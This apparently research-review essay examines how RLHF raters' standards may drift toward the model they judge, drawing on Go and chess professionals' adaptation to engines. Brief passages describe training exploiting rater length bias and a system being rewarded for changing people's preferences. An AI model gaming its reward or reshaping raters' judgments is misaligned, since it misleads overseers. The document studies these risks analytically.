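# Human feedback when raters learn their standards from the AI model they rate

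## How models learn from human judgments, and how those judgments can depend on the model

Developers train AI models such as chatbots partly on human judgments of the models' output. People called raters read pairs of answers and say which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. A rater's standard for a good answer consists of the features she considers, how much weight she gives each, and the level an answer has to reach. The usual training methods treat this standard as fixed and use more judgments to measure it more precisely. But raters read a great deal of model output, and reading it may change what they think a good answer is. Professional Go and chess players have had a similar experience with game-playing programs, and their moves are on public record.

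One example is a move in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can then invade underneath, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner. Professionals who learned the game before 2016 learned not to do this early. The invader gets a small safe territory, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, and professionals thought the wall's influence on later fighting was worth far more. Lin (2017) wrote in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that anyone who tried the early invasion would have been ridiculed.

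Then AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, began to play it. Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, said in a commentary for the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo invaded early in only two of the 60 online games it played under the name Master, and that even this was shocking because it "defied the common knowledge of pros". In a later series of 50 games, AlphaGo invaded early about 40 times. Professionals began to do the same. A contributor to the American Go E-Journal saw several games in which Ke Jie, then widely considered the best player in the world, made the invasion, once as early as the third move. By April 2018, in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's Reviews, Episode 11*, Redmond was explaining how to answer the invasion and said he had been "pretty sure" his opponent would play it. He may not have approved of the move, but a professional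 has little reason to prepare for a move that only weak players make.

Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explained that AlphaGo left out a few exchanges of stones that the textbook sequence included after the invasion. Those exchanges strengthened the opponent's wall. Omitting them kept the corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent only moderate influence. By Lin's account, players still thought the old sequence was a bad trade, but they came to accept the invasion with the new continuation.

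Suppose a developer employs one of these professionals as a rater in 2015 and again in 2018, and shows her the same position both times with the same two candidate moves, the invasion and a conventional one. She calls the invasion bad in 2015 but good in 2018, after a year or two of study with a program like AlphaGo. The developer must then decide how to treat the two conflicting judgments.

### From comparisons to a trained model

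The answer depends on how verdicts enter training. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers, A and B, to a prompt $x$, and a rater picks one. Her choice is a comparative verdict. After collecting many thousands of these, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r$, the predicted quality. The link between the numbers and the choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

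$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Fitting means searching for the reward model whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Elo chess ratings, in their common form, use the same curve with different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%.

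The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether either answer was good.

The developer next trains the original model against the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

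$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers $y$. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting version $\pi_0$. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those the raters compared.

Developers often collect more judgments after training because the trained model writes answers that nobody has judged. Raters compare these new answers, the developer refits the reward model, and training resumes. A rater who stays for several rounds therefore reads many answers from successive versions of the same model.

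Raters also give absolute verdicts, on whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, set out a simple rule for these, using Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the quality the visitor perceives and $\tau$ for her threshold, the quality an answer must reach before she accepts it. Then

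$$\text{both are bad} \quad \text{if} \quad \max(q_A, q_B) < \tau$$

and otherwise she votes for the better answer. Say A is worth 6 to her and B is worth 4. With a threshold of 5 she votes for A. With a threshold of 7 she rejects both, though she still thinks A the better of the two. She would also reject both if her threshold stayed at 5 and she read more closely, found more flaws, and marked A down to 4.5. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. They separate both from causes outside the voter, such as harder prompts or a change to the website, and it was by ruling out causes of that kind that they could attribute to the voters a steady rise in "both are bad" votes on models that had not changed.

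A higher threshold should have little effect on comparisons, because a person can choose between two answers side by side without using a threshold. Chen and colleagues point out, however, that raising it removes some pairs from the decisive votes, and the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stays steady only if the removed pairs resemble the rest.

### Where the fixed rater enters

The score $r(x,A)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging, when, or what she has read before. Under this formula, two verdicts on the same pair are therefore draws from the same distribution, and any disagreement between them is noise. If the Go professional preferred one move in 2015 and the other in 2018, the best fit to those two verdicts gives the moves equal scores, even though she didn't consider them equal in either year.

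Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the missing place. They attach to the reward a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They also let the state change in response to what the AI system does. Put into the notation above, and leaving out the element of chance that Carroll and colleagues allow, the rater at time $t$ follows

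$$P_t(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\theta_t}(x,A) - r_{\theta_t}(x,B))}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the model output she sees at that time. The standard method amounts to assuming that $\theta_t$ never moves.

When the rater's standard moves because of $y_t$, her feedback becomes endogenous feedback: human judgments that depend partly on the model being judged, because exposure to that model has changed the rater's standard. Exposure means any contact with a model's output or evaluations that could have this effect. The test is whether she would have judged differently had she spent the same months reading some other model's output, or none.

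Raters' standards often drift for reasons that don't count as endogenous feedback, such as conversations with colleagues or new instructions from the developer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people whom researchers had trained to judge by a particular rule recorded preferences that fitted the rule better than an untrained group's did (p = 0.0012 for one rule and 0.0025 for another). The researchers caused this change, not a model, but it shows that recorded preferences can be shifted. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an effect closer to endogenous feedback, in which raters come to prefer unconditionally validating answers the longer they are exposed to the material. This hypothesis has yet to be tested, and a rising trend would not be enough to confirm it, because the mix of tasks can change over the same period.

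Carroll and colleagues offer one interpretation of reward modelling in which the developer measures a rater once, at $\theta_0$, and then trains the model indefinitely to please her as she was then, even if she changes. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A reward model fitted to him at that point favours answers that encourage those patterns, even if he was going to question them later. Refitting the reward model at every round avoids this, but then the model is trained on whatever standards it has led the rater to adopt. Carroll and colleagues show that training on people's current reactions can reward a system for changing them.

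### Four changes that look alike

If the log shows that a rater rejected a certain kind of answer in January and approved a similar one in June, there are at least four possible explanations.

The rater may have new beliefs about what works. The Go professional wanted to win in both 2015 and 2018, and only her opinion of which moves lead to a win had changed. Evidence about results could change that opinion back.

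A rater's aims may also change. After months of reading model prose, an essay rater who once valued an odd personal voice might come to want evenness and polish for their own sake. No fact about the essays would directly show that she was mistaken.

The rater's threshold for passing an answer may have changed while her ranking of answers stayed the same. Perhaps she has stopped hoping for better answers and now passes ones she used to fail. Side-by-side comparisons from both months would help distinguish this from a change in her beliefs or aims, which is one reason to collect them alongside absolute verdicts.

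Finally, her standard may not have changed, and the June answer may simply have fooled her. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how this happens with length. A rater who is tired or cannot evaluate the content may assume that longer answers are better. The reward model learns this correlation, and training then exploits it. If this rater saw that the answer was padded, she would withdraw her approval by her own standard. More time or better tools would fix the problem, but they would not restore a standard that had changed. The boundary between the two cases is not always clear, since a rater who approves enough padded answers may come to believe that length is a sign of care.

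The variable $\theta$ does not distinguish these cases because it combines beliefs and preferences, and the log does not distinguish them either. To know which change occurred, a developer needs additional evidence, such as a record of how the approved answers turned out or a second, slower reading by the same rater.

### Informed and imitative shifts

When a rater's standard has moved towards the model's, the shift is informed if a check independent of the model shows that the new standard serves the rater's own aims better. Otherwise, it is imitative. By design, a shift counts as imitative until someone produces such a check, so it can later be reclassified as informed even if the rater hasn't changed her mind again.

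*古典的胜利* (2016), an essay in the Shanghai daily 文汇报, gives a good close-up description of imitation. The writer, a Go fan, watched the broadcasts of AlphaGo's first game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 80 drew groans and mockery from commentators, including professionals, who saw it as the sort of slack move only a machine would play. The writer thought it resembled the style of Lee Chang-ho, an earlier Korean champion. Then AlphaGo won, and the same audience went from groundless arrogance to equally groundless submission. This is one spectator's impression of one afternoon, and the win was real evidence that AlphaGo was strong, but it was very little evidence about whether move 80 was good.

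A test of skill can easily lose its independence from the training it evaluates. Go and chess programs, known as engines, score moves, and a Go engine usually scores them by win rate, its estimate of the chance of winning from a given position. If players study with an engine and a researcher then grades their moves by a similar engine's win rate, copying will register as improvement whether or not the players have become harder to beat. Professionals' moves have come closer to the moves engines recommend, but TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who trains with engines, interprets the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* as showing a minimal effect on how well humans play. Games won against opponents who had not studied with engines would be a better check, though such opponents are now hard to find among professionals.

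### What Go and chess can show

Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for a win or a loss. Players agree about who won even when they disagree about a move. Researchers can also compare play before and after strong engines arrived, because professional games are recorded move by move and the engines' arrival dates are known. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and according to TuesdayBornWhale, players have had wide access to superhuman open-source engines since 2017.

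Professionals now spend several hours a day playing against engines and analysing games with them, according to *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Much of this study concerns joseki, standard sequences of moves in one corner that experts accept as fair to both sides. Many players use the engine KataGo, which reports an expected margin in points as well as a win rate. Nate Morse, the Go teacher Lantz interviews in *go lives*, thinks the points margin made KataGo more useful for teaching because people judge a game by counting points.

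Points also show roughly how far ahead the engines are. White, who moves second, normally receives about 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. A weaker player can instead take a handicap by placing extra stones at the start, and two stones are worth roughly 18 points. According to Morse, another engine, FineArt, has won about 90% of its games against professionals with a two-stone handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, took two stones against KataGo and won the match two games to one, with some of the engine's handicap settings turned down.

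Chess differs from Go in a few ways that matter later. Games can be drawn, engines traditionally give their scores in pawns (+1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn), and players had analysed the game heavily with engines long before the Go programs appeared. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours in 2017, beat the best specialised program of the time and still came up with new strategies. Chess players have therefore been exposed to engines in several waves, rather than all at once as Go players were.

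Ratings of essays or advice are harder to check against results. An essay has no final score, and it may take years to find out that advice was bad, if anyone ever does. Readers can check factual claims, but they can often check their ratings of tone, emphasis or judgment only against the opinion of another reader, who may have been exposed to the same model.

Go engines also differ from chatbots in that they don't learn from people's opinions of their output. The first AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing itself, and AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Neither learned from professionals' opinions of its moves. Hassabis writes that commentators first took move 37 of the second game against Lee for a mistake, and Dean reports the engineers' estimate that a human would have played it with a chance of one in 10,000. If those commentators had been raters in RLHF, their verdicts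 would have trained AlphaGo not to play the move. A chatbot's training pushes it towards answers that people find convincing, but a Go engine's training has no such effect on its moves. The games therefore show how a machine can change experts' standards without being rewarded for winning them over.

Even in Go, the final result doesn't show which of 200 moves deserved the credit. Lantz and Morse also discuss how the best move against a perfect opponent may not be the best against the actual one, which is why KataGo has a separate mode for handicap games, trained for play against weaker opponents. A professional who adopts an engine's top move may be choosing a line that works for the engine because it can handle everything that follows.

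## Professional Go games before and after strong engines

Go professionals began to play differently after 2016, and every large study of their game records has found this change. It is harder to establish whether they also got better, because nearly all of this research uses an engine to grade human moves.

### How an engine grades a move

Take a position from a recorded game. The engine finds its own best move there, then estimates the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player actually made. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call the difference the human-AI gap:

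$$\Delta_k = V(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{AI}})) - V(S_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{human}}))$$

Here $S_{k+1}(a)$ is the position after move $a$, and $V$ is the engine's win rate for the player who has just moved. If the engine's choice would leave her with a 52% chance of winning and her own move leaves 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. If she plays the engine's move, the gap is zero. An engine can grade old games as easily as new ones, so moves from 1955 and 2019 are graded on the same scale.

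*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision quality index equal to 100 minus the gap, so the move in the example scores 97. The researchers used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, with 10,000 simulated continuations for each move. They then estimated how quality differed from year to year, controlling for who was playing so that a new generation of stronger players would not by itself raise the estimates. Estimated quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

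The flat stretch is a little strange because professionals studied openings intensively throughout those decades. Either their research gained them almost nothing, or it gained them something that KataGo's win rates don't measure. Shin and colleagues note a slight improvement in the first ten moves during the 1980s, which then disappeared. They suggest that players may have found better openings and dropped them without recognizing their value. That explanation assumes KataGo is right about the openings.

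*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) is the best source on the size of the recent change. It grades 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, taking 30 moves (15 per player) from each of 24,973 games played from 2015 through 2019. It compares moves before and after February 2017, when the public got Leela, the first program stronger than the best professionals that anyone could run at home. Before that date, the average opening move was 2.47 points of win rate worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of roughly 30%.

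An earlier draft of the same research, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, reports the same estimates from a slightly larger sample and breaks them down further. Players had been closing the gap by about 0.007 points a quarter before the release, and they closed it by about 0.12 points a quarter afterwards. They also made fewer large mistakes. Choi and colleagues count an error whenever a move lowers the win rate by ten points or more. A player made 0.13 of these in an average opening over the whole period, and the release brought the count down by 0.055. A player's single worst opening move cost 5.65 points on average, and that fell by 1.4. (The draft's introduction gives a much bigger reduction, 0.15 to 0.50 errors a game, which cannot describe openings that contain only 0.13 errors to begin with.)

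### Whether engines caused the change

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else happened to professional Go around 2017. Three comparisons between groups of players help.

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. A professional in uniform spends most of his time on base, enters a tournament once a month at most, and has neither the hours nor the computer to study with an engine. Shin and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in 2020. Their data cover about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, graded by Leela Zero, an open-source engine released in October 2017. They compared players whose service had kept them from engines for at least six months with players who were free to study, using the regression

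$$\Delta_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta \cdot \text{Access}_i \cdot \text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\Delta_{it}$ is player $i$'s average gap in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between players, and $\tau_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone that month. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change among players with access. From AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 until October 2017 it was −0.076, with a standard error of 0.133, which is indistinguishable from no effect. After October 2017 it was −0.278, with a standard error of 0.094. So the free players pulled ahead, but only once they could run an engine themselves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, plotted the two groups month by month and found a clear decline in the gap for players with access and an almost flat line for the soldiers.

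Military service might worsen play even without the loss of engines. To check, Shin and colleagues looked at men who served in 2015, before strong engines were available, and found no significant effect of service (0.081, standard error 0.090). This is reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of a tenth of a point. Soldiers also miss practice with colleagues who have been studying with engines, so some of the 0.278 may reflect what players learn from each other rather than directly from engines.

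Shin and colleagues conclude in 2021 that players learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. AlphaGo's developers published only its moves, whereas Leela Zero displayed candidate moves, a win rate for each, and a predicted continuation. "Reasoning" seems a generous word for this, since a win rate and a line of play don't explain why a move is good. From October 2017, players could certainly check any position as often as they liked, including the ones they had just misplayed. The timing is equally consistent with players learning from better explanations and with their learning from much heavier exposure.

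The second comparison is between countries. AlphaGo played its best-known matches in South Korea and China, and Choi and colleagues note that people there searched for it far more than people in Japan (Google's interest scores were 100 for China, 97 for South Korea and 5 for Japan). After Leela's release, Chinese and South Korean professionals improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese ones, depending on the controls, and the countries had not diverged this way before. Public searches are a crude measure of what professionals were studying. Japanese players also had engines, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

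The third comparison is by age. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players. When Choi and colleagues split the sample more finely, teenagers gained most, players in their twenties somewhat less, and players over thirty least. The younger players' extra gain was small and unsteady through 2017, then jumped to 0.29 points in early 2018, a few months after Leela Zero appeared. The gap between countries widened in the same quarter. These results agree well with those for the Korean soldiers, and each of the three comparisons relies on a somewhat different assumption. Together they are good evidence that access to engines moved professionals' opening play towards the engines' choices.

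### Novel moves and memorised moves

Players' moves might have become more like the engine's just because the players memorized its moves. Shin and colleagues considered this possibility in their 2023 study, starting with a measure of novelty.

For each game they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their database, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that leaves known territory at move 10 gets a novelty index of 50. The index tends to drift downwards over the decades, because the stock of known sequences keeps growing and a game takes longer to leave it. After superhuman engines arrived it jumped. They then estimated

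$$\text{DQI} = \beta_1\,\text{After} + \beta_2\,\text{Novel} + \beta_3\,(\text{After} \times \text{Novel}) + \text{controls}$$

where DQI is the decision quality index, After marks moves played in the engine era, and Novel marks the move that broke new ground. The estimates were 0.598, −0.608 and 0.515. Before engines, then, a novel move was about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary one. Ordinary moves later improved by 0.6 points and novel moves by 1.1, which almost closed the difference.

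The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. By this definition, a game has one novel move among the 60 that KataGo graded, so novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. An early novel move could still lead to better ordinary moves later, but the regression doesn't test that, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

Their tests against memorisation are more persuasive. About 40% of the human moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice. When they excluded those moves, quality still rose after 2016 by a similar amount. Quality also improved in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games are unique by move 21 and players are therefore unlikely to have seen the whole position before. Players' replies also improved when an opponent departed from the engine's line, at which point a memorised sequence no longer helps.

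After strong engines appeared, players made novel moves earlier in the game, even when KataGo would have chosen a different move. Shin and colleagues also had an engine play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the database as though they dated from just before the engine era, and recalculated. If players had been copying novelties from their engines at home, many of those novelties should now have counted as old, but the trend hardly changed.

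These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that professionals recite memorised moves and don't know how to continue when those run out. They are weaker evidence against more ordinary kinds of copying. A whole-board position may be new at move 30 even though one corner exactly copies something the player studied last week. Engines display several good candidates with their win rates, so a player who plays a memorised second-best move counts as having departed from the engine. The 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what hundreds of professionals could find by exploring positions for years.

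A player can also imitate the engines without memorising anything in particular, by absorbing a general preference such as taking the corner early and worrying less about the opponent's wall. She will apply it in positions she has never seen and against opponents who deviate, and KataGo will rate her moves highly each time. The tests show that players generalise what they took from the engines, but they could generalise a bad preference as well as a good one.

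### Fewer corner patterns

Players start most games with standard corner patterns, and game records show that professionals' patterns have become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, about 15 million moves. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players engage, and calculated each pattern's share of each year's total. Their definition is looser than the usual meaning of joseki because it includes sequences that nobody has judged fair.

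The five most popular patterns of the pre-engine years quickly fell out of use after 2017. Four of the five most popular patterns since then had been rare before. The most popular one rose from practically 0% to 18.7%. The four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13% of play in the years before Leela, and their share then rose to 37%.

Choi and colleagues also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

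$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If $n$ patterns were all equally common, the index $H$ would be $1/n$. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from choosing among 200 equally common patterns to 20.

This narrowing is compatible with the finding that games became more novel. The novelty index compares a whole-board sequence with everything played earlier, so a mass switch to new corner patterns will make games leave the old records sooner, even if players are copying each other. Neither result shows whether the narrowing is good. Players would drop most of the 200 patterns if they found them slightly unfair to one side, but they would also do so if they all deferred to one program. Choi and colleagues report that the new patterns are better balanced, but they measure balance by an engine's win rates.

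The study has no comparison group, so its case for attributing the change to engines depends on the shares having been steady for well over a decade and then moving abruptly. The players' use of time is also consistent with that explanation. They now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later parts of the game, as one would expect if they had worked out the openings at home.

The strongest professionals changed the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth, against 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players are better able to work out why an engine's unexplained move is good, and also have nobody else to learn from. But in their study of move quality, less skilled professionals gained more. This may be entirely because weaker players had more room to improve. Still, if better grades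 came only from copying patterns, one would expect the strongest players to have gained the most, because they adopted the leading patterns the most.

### When the engine both teaches and grades

Professionals studied with Leela Zero, and researchers then graded their moves with it. The 2023 study used KataGo instead, but KataGo also learned by playing itself, and professionals study with it too. Copying an engine's moves can therefore raise a player's grade in any of these studies, even when the copied move is a mistake the engines share. A developer who judged raters by how often they agreed with the model they were rating would have the same problem.

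Shin and colleagues describe a 13-year-old professional who used an engine to cheat in an online tournament game in September 2020 and confessed two months later. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in the other 51 games of her career. They present this as a validation, and it does show that the gap shrinks when somebody plays like an engine. But the gap would have shrunk in the same way if she had learned to find those moves herself.

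Their second validation is a weaker answer to the objection than it looks, because its result is nearly true by arithmetic. Across the first 150 moves of their Korean games, winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88. Moves closer to the engine's standard therefore go with winning, and the rules decide who wins, not the engine. But both players start at about 50%, so for one of them to end up winning, the other has to give away more win rate. A difference of 0.45 points over some 75 moves each comes to 34 points, which would put the eventual winner at about 84% by move 150. Any program that can tell who is ahead late in a game would produce a similar result, even if it evaluates openings poorly.

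Opening moves make a better test, because most of the game is still to come when the engine grades them. Choi and colleagues found that a player whose first 15 moves were one point better on average had about 14% higher odds of winning, after controlling for who the two players were. In an even game, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. This result does not follow from arithmetic alone, so the engine's evaluation of an opening carries information about which human will win.

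Better moves raise a player's chance of winning by less than the engine's win rates suggest, though. Gaining one point on each of 15 moves adds up to 15 percentage points by the engine's estimate, but the player's actual chance of winning rises by about 3. This is probably because the engine's win rate assumes that engines will play the rest of the game, while the average human move in the Korean data loses about 3.5 points, so a modest early lead often disappears. At the same ratio, the 0.76-point improvement since 2017 would raise a player's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

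Choi and colleagues also looked at game results. After Leela's release, the younger players, who had improved most, became about 3 percentage points more likely to win. No engine graded that outcome, so it is the best evidence in these studies for an informed shift, but it has two weaknesses. First, young players tend to get stronger with age and older ones to decline, and the estimate's control for each player's yearly ranking may not remove the whole effect. Second, adding opening quality, errors and worst mistakes to the statistical model reduced the younger players' advantage by only about a fifth, so most of their extra wins came from something other than the opening moves that the engine had graded.

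So the objection casts doubt on the size of the reported improvement more than on its existence. Some of the change was real improvement, since openings that the engine grades higher win more games. It is not yet clear from the game records how much of the 0.76 points is improvement of this kind, and how much is a shift towards moves that the engine rates higher but that make no difference in games between humans. Results from the Korean soldiers could help. Shin and colleagues report that the soldiers' moves did not improve, but not whether they began losing more often to fellow professionals who had engines.

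### Does the improvement stop at move 60?

A Go teacher has argued that professionals have improved only in about the first 60 moves of a game. If that is right, players have learned a set of openings but little that helps them in the later fighting, which decides most games.

The 2023 study can't settle this, since Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves. They explain the cut-off by citing the 2021 Korean study, saying that learning seems to be concentrated in moves 1 to 60. But in the Korean study, Shin and colleagues counted each player's moves separately and found the improvement in moves 1 to 50, which is roughly the first 100 moves of the game. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the curves from before and after the engines coincide. On this evidence, the teacher is right that the gains run out but puts the limit about 40 moves too early. The 2023 data, however, show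 improvement in moves 21 to 50, and Shin and colleagues do not claim any for moves 51 to 60.

Choi and colleagues provide another check. They estimated how much more younger players improved than older ones, first over moves 1 to 30, then over moves 1 to 60, and so on up to move 180. These are running averages, so a large gain in the opening raises all the later figures. The contribution of each new block of 30 moves can be calculated from these averages.

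| Moves of the game | Younger players' extra gain, averaged from move 1 (points of win rate) | Implied extra gain in the last 30 moves of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| 1–60 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| 1–90 | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| 1–120 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| 1–150 | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| 1–180 | 0.053 (indistinguishable from zero) | not calculated |

The implied figures are rough, and the last rows are the least reliable because shorter games drop out. About 11% of the observations are missing at move 150 and 28% at move 180. Up to move 120, the sample is nearly constant and the younger players' advantage declines slowly, with no abrupt change at move 60. This difference between age groups doesn't measure improvement they shared, and ordinary maturing could account for part of it. But it is consistent with the Korean study's finding that the gains end somewhere after move 100.

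It is fairly clear why the gains fade after the opening. Choi and colleagues point out that a professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine sees similar openings 100 times, but each middle-game position only once. Because those positions don't recur, the player has to draw general lessons from them, which are harder to extract from a win rate.

The style of the middle game has changed, however. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the parts of a position depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point of the board, added a stone at random, and recorded how the predictions changed for every group of stones and every contested area. Groups and areas whose predictions change together are strongly linked, and the links are stronger at close range. A position's tension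 is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which grows when many parts of the board are interdependent. They summed the average tension over moves 1 to 200 to get one total for each four-year period, using about 150 games per period.

Professionals after 2016 played with consistently more tension than those of 2000 to 2015, close to Leela Zero's level of tension. They also played slightly nearer to the previous move and touched enemy stones more often than their predecessors, while the programs in the computer tournaments that Cerioli and colleagues studied tended to do the opposite. This suggests that the professionals did not simply copy where engines put their stones. General skill doesn't explain the increase in tension either, since stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones.

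This makes the flat part of the Korean curves harder to interpret. If middle-game positions have become more tangled and professionals lose no more win rate in them than before, they may be handling harder problems equally well, an improvement that would not show up in the human-AI gap. Cerioli and colleagues find, however, that human errors still mount through the late middle game while the engines' errors stay low.

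Their results also suggest that engines don't explain the whole change. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect this with Crazy Stone, an early program that chose moves by simulating many games. But Choi and colleagues rate Crazy Stone below 2,000 Elo points when the best humans had about 3,800, so professionals had no reason to learn from it. Probably either something else was already changing their style or the mix of tournaments in the archive was shifting, and engines then accelerated the trend.

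### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Playing an engine tests the whole game at once, and the rules of Go determine the result. Shin Jinseo took such a test in Seoul in July 2026, when he won a two-stone match against KataGo by two games to one.

Opening knowledge alone could not have produced Shin Jinseo's results against KataGo. The handicap gives him a lead of about 18 points, and he makes about 108 moves in a game of average length. To stay ahead, he can lose a net average of no more than about a sixth of a point per move to an opponent far stronger than any human. FineArt won 90% of its games against professionals at the same handicap, and a player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. The comparison is loose, because Shin is much better than the average professional and KataGo was not at its full handicap settings.

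It is less clear that he owes this skill to engines. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin Jinseo, whose moves normally match KataGo's more often than any other professional's, won by giving up that way of playing. If so, he benefited from knowing when the engine's preferred move is wrong for a human protecting a lead. Years of practice against KataGo may also have helped him, because it has weaknesses that a human can learn to exploit. Three games by one exceptional player are not enough to separate these explanations. There is also no earlier result to compare them with, because KataGo did not exist in 2015 and no professional could have played it with two stones then.

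## Tournament chess as engines improved

Chess players have practised against machines since 1977, when the first commercial chess computer went on sale. The early models played no better than amateurs. By the mid-2000s, programs on ordinary PCs were stronger than any human. From 2018, players could use new neural-network engines, which reversed some of the evaluations they had learned from older engines. Chess records can therefore show what happens when experts learn part of their standard from a machine that was wrong.

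### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

During the Cold War, chess had many opponents who had not trained with machines, though such opponents are scarce in professional Go today. Western Europeans could buy chess computers starting in 1977. The Soviet Union made no competitive models, and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out until about 1989.

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) followed 19,285 tournament players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000. They estimated how players' results changed once shops in their region sold chess computers, controlling for each player's usual level and age and for the calendar year. Access raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, enough to lift the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Results in the two regions had moved in parallel before 1977. Western players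 pulled ahead while only they had the machines, and the gap closed after 1989.

In games between the regions, access made a player 6 percentage points more likely to win, much more than 11 rating points would suggest. This is probably because players gain rating points only at an opponent's expense, so improvements that Western players shared would have partly cancelled out in games against each other.

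In those games, players with machines won more often against players without them. This is the clearest informed shift in the records of either game, because it was measured by wins and not by an engine's grades. Gaessler and Piezunka also scored the moves with Stockfish, a modern open-source engine, but that result is weaker. With access to a machine, the estimated average loss per move fell by 0.36 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with a standard error of 0.30, so the true loss may not have fallen at all.

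Because access differed only between two regions, anything else that helped Western chess in the same years would produce the same pattern in the data. Two further patterns make the machines a more likely cause. Players gained mainly if the best computer on sale was stronger than they were. They also seem to have improved more with White. Early computers always opened the same way as White, so their owners usually took White themselves. The average loss fell by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black, although the difference could be chance.

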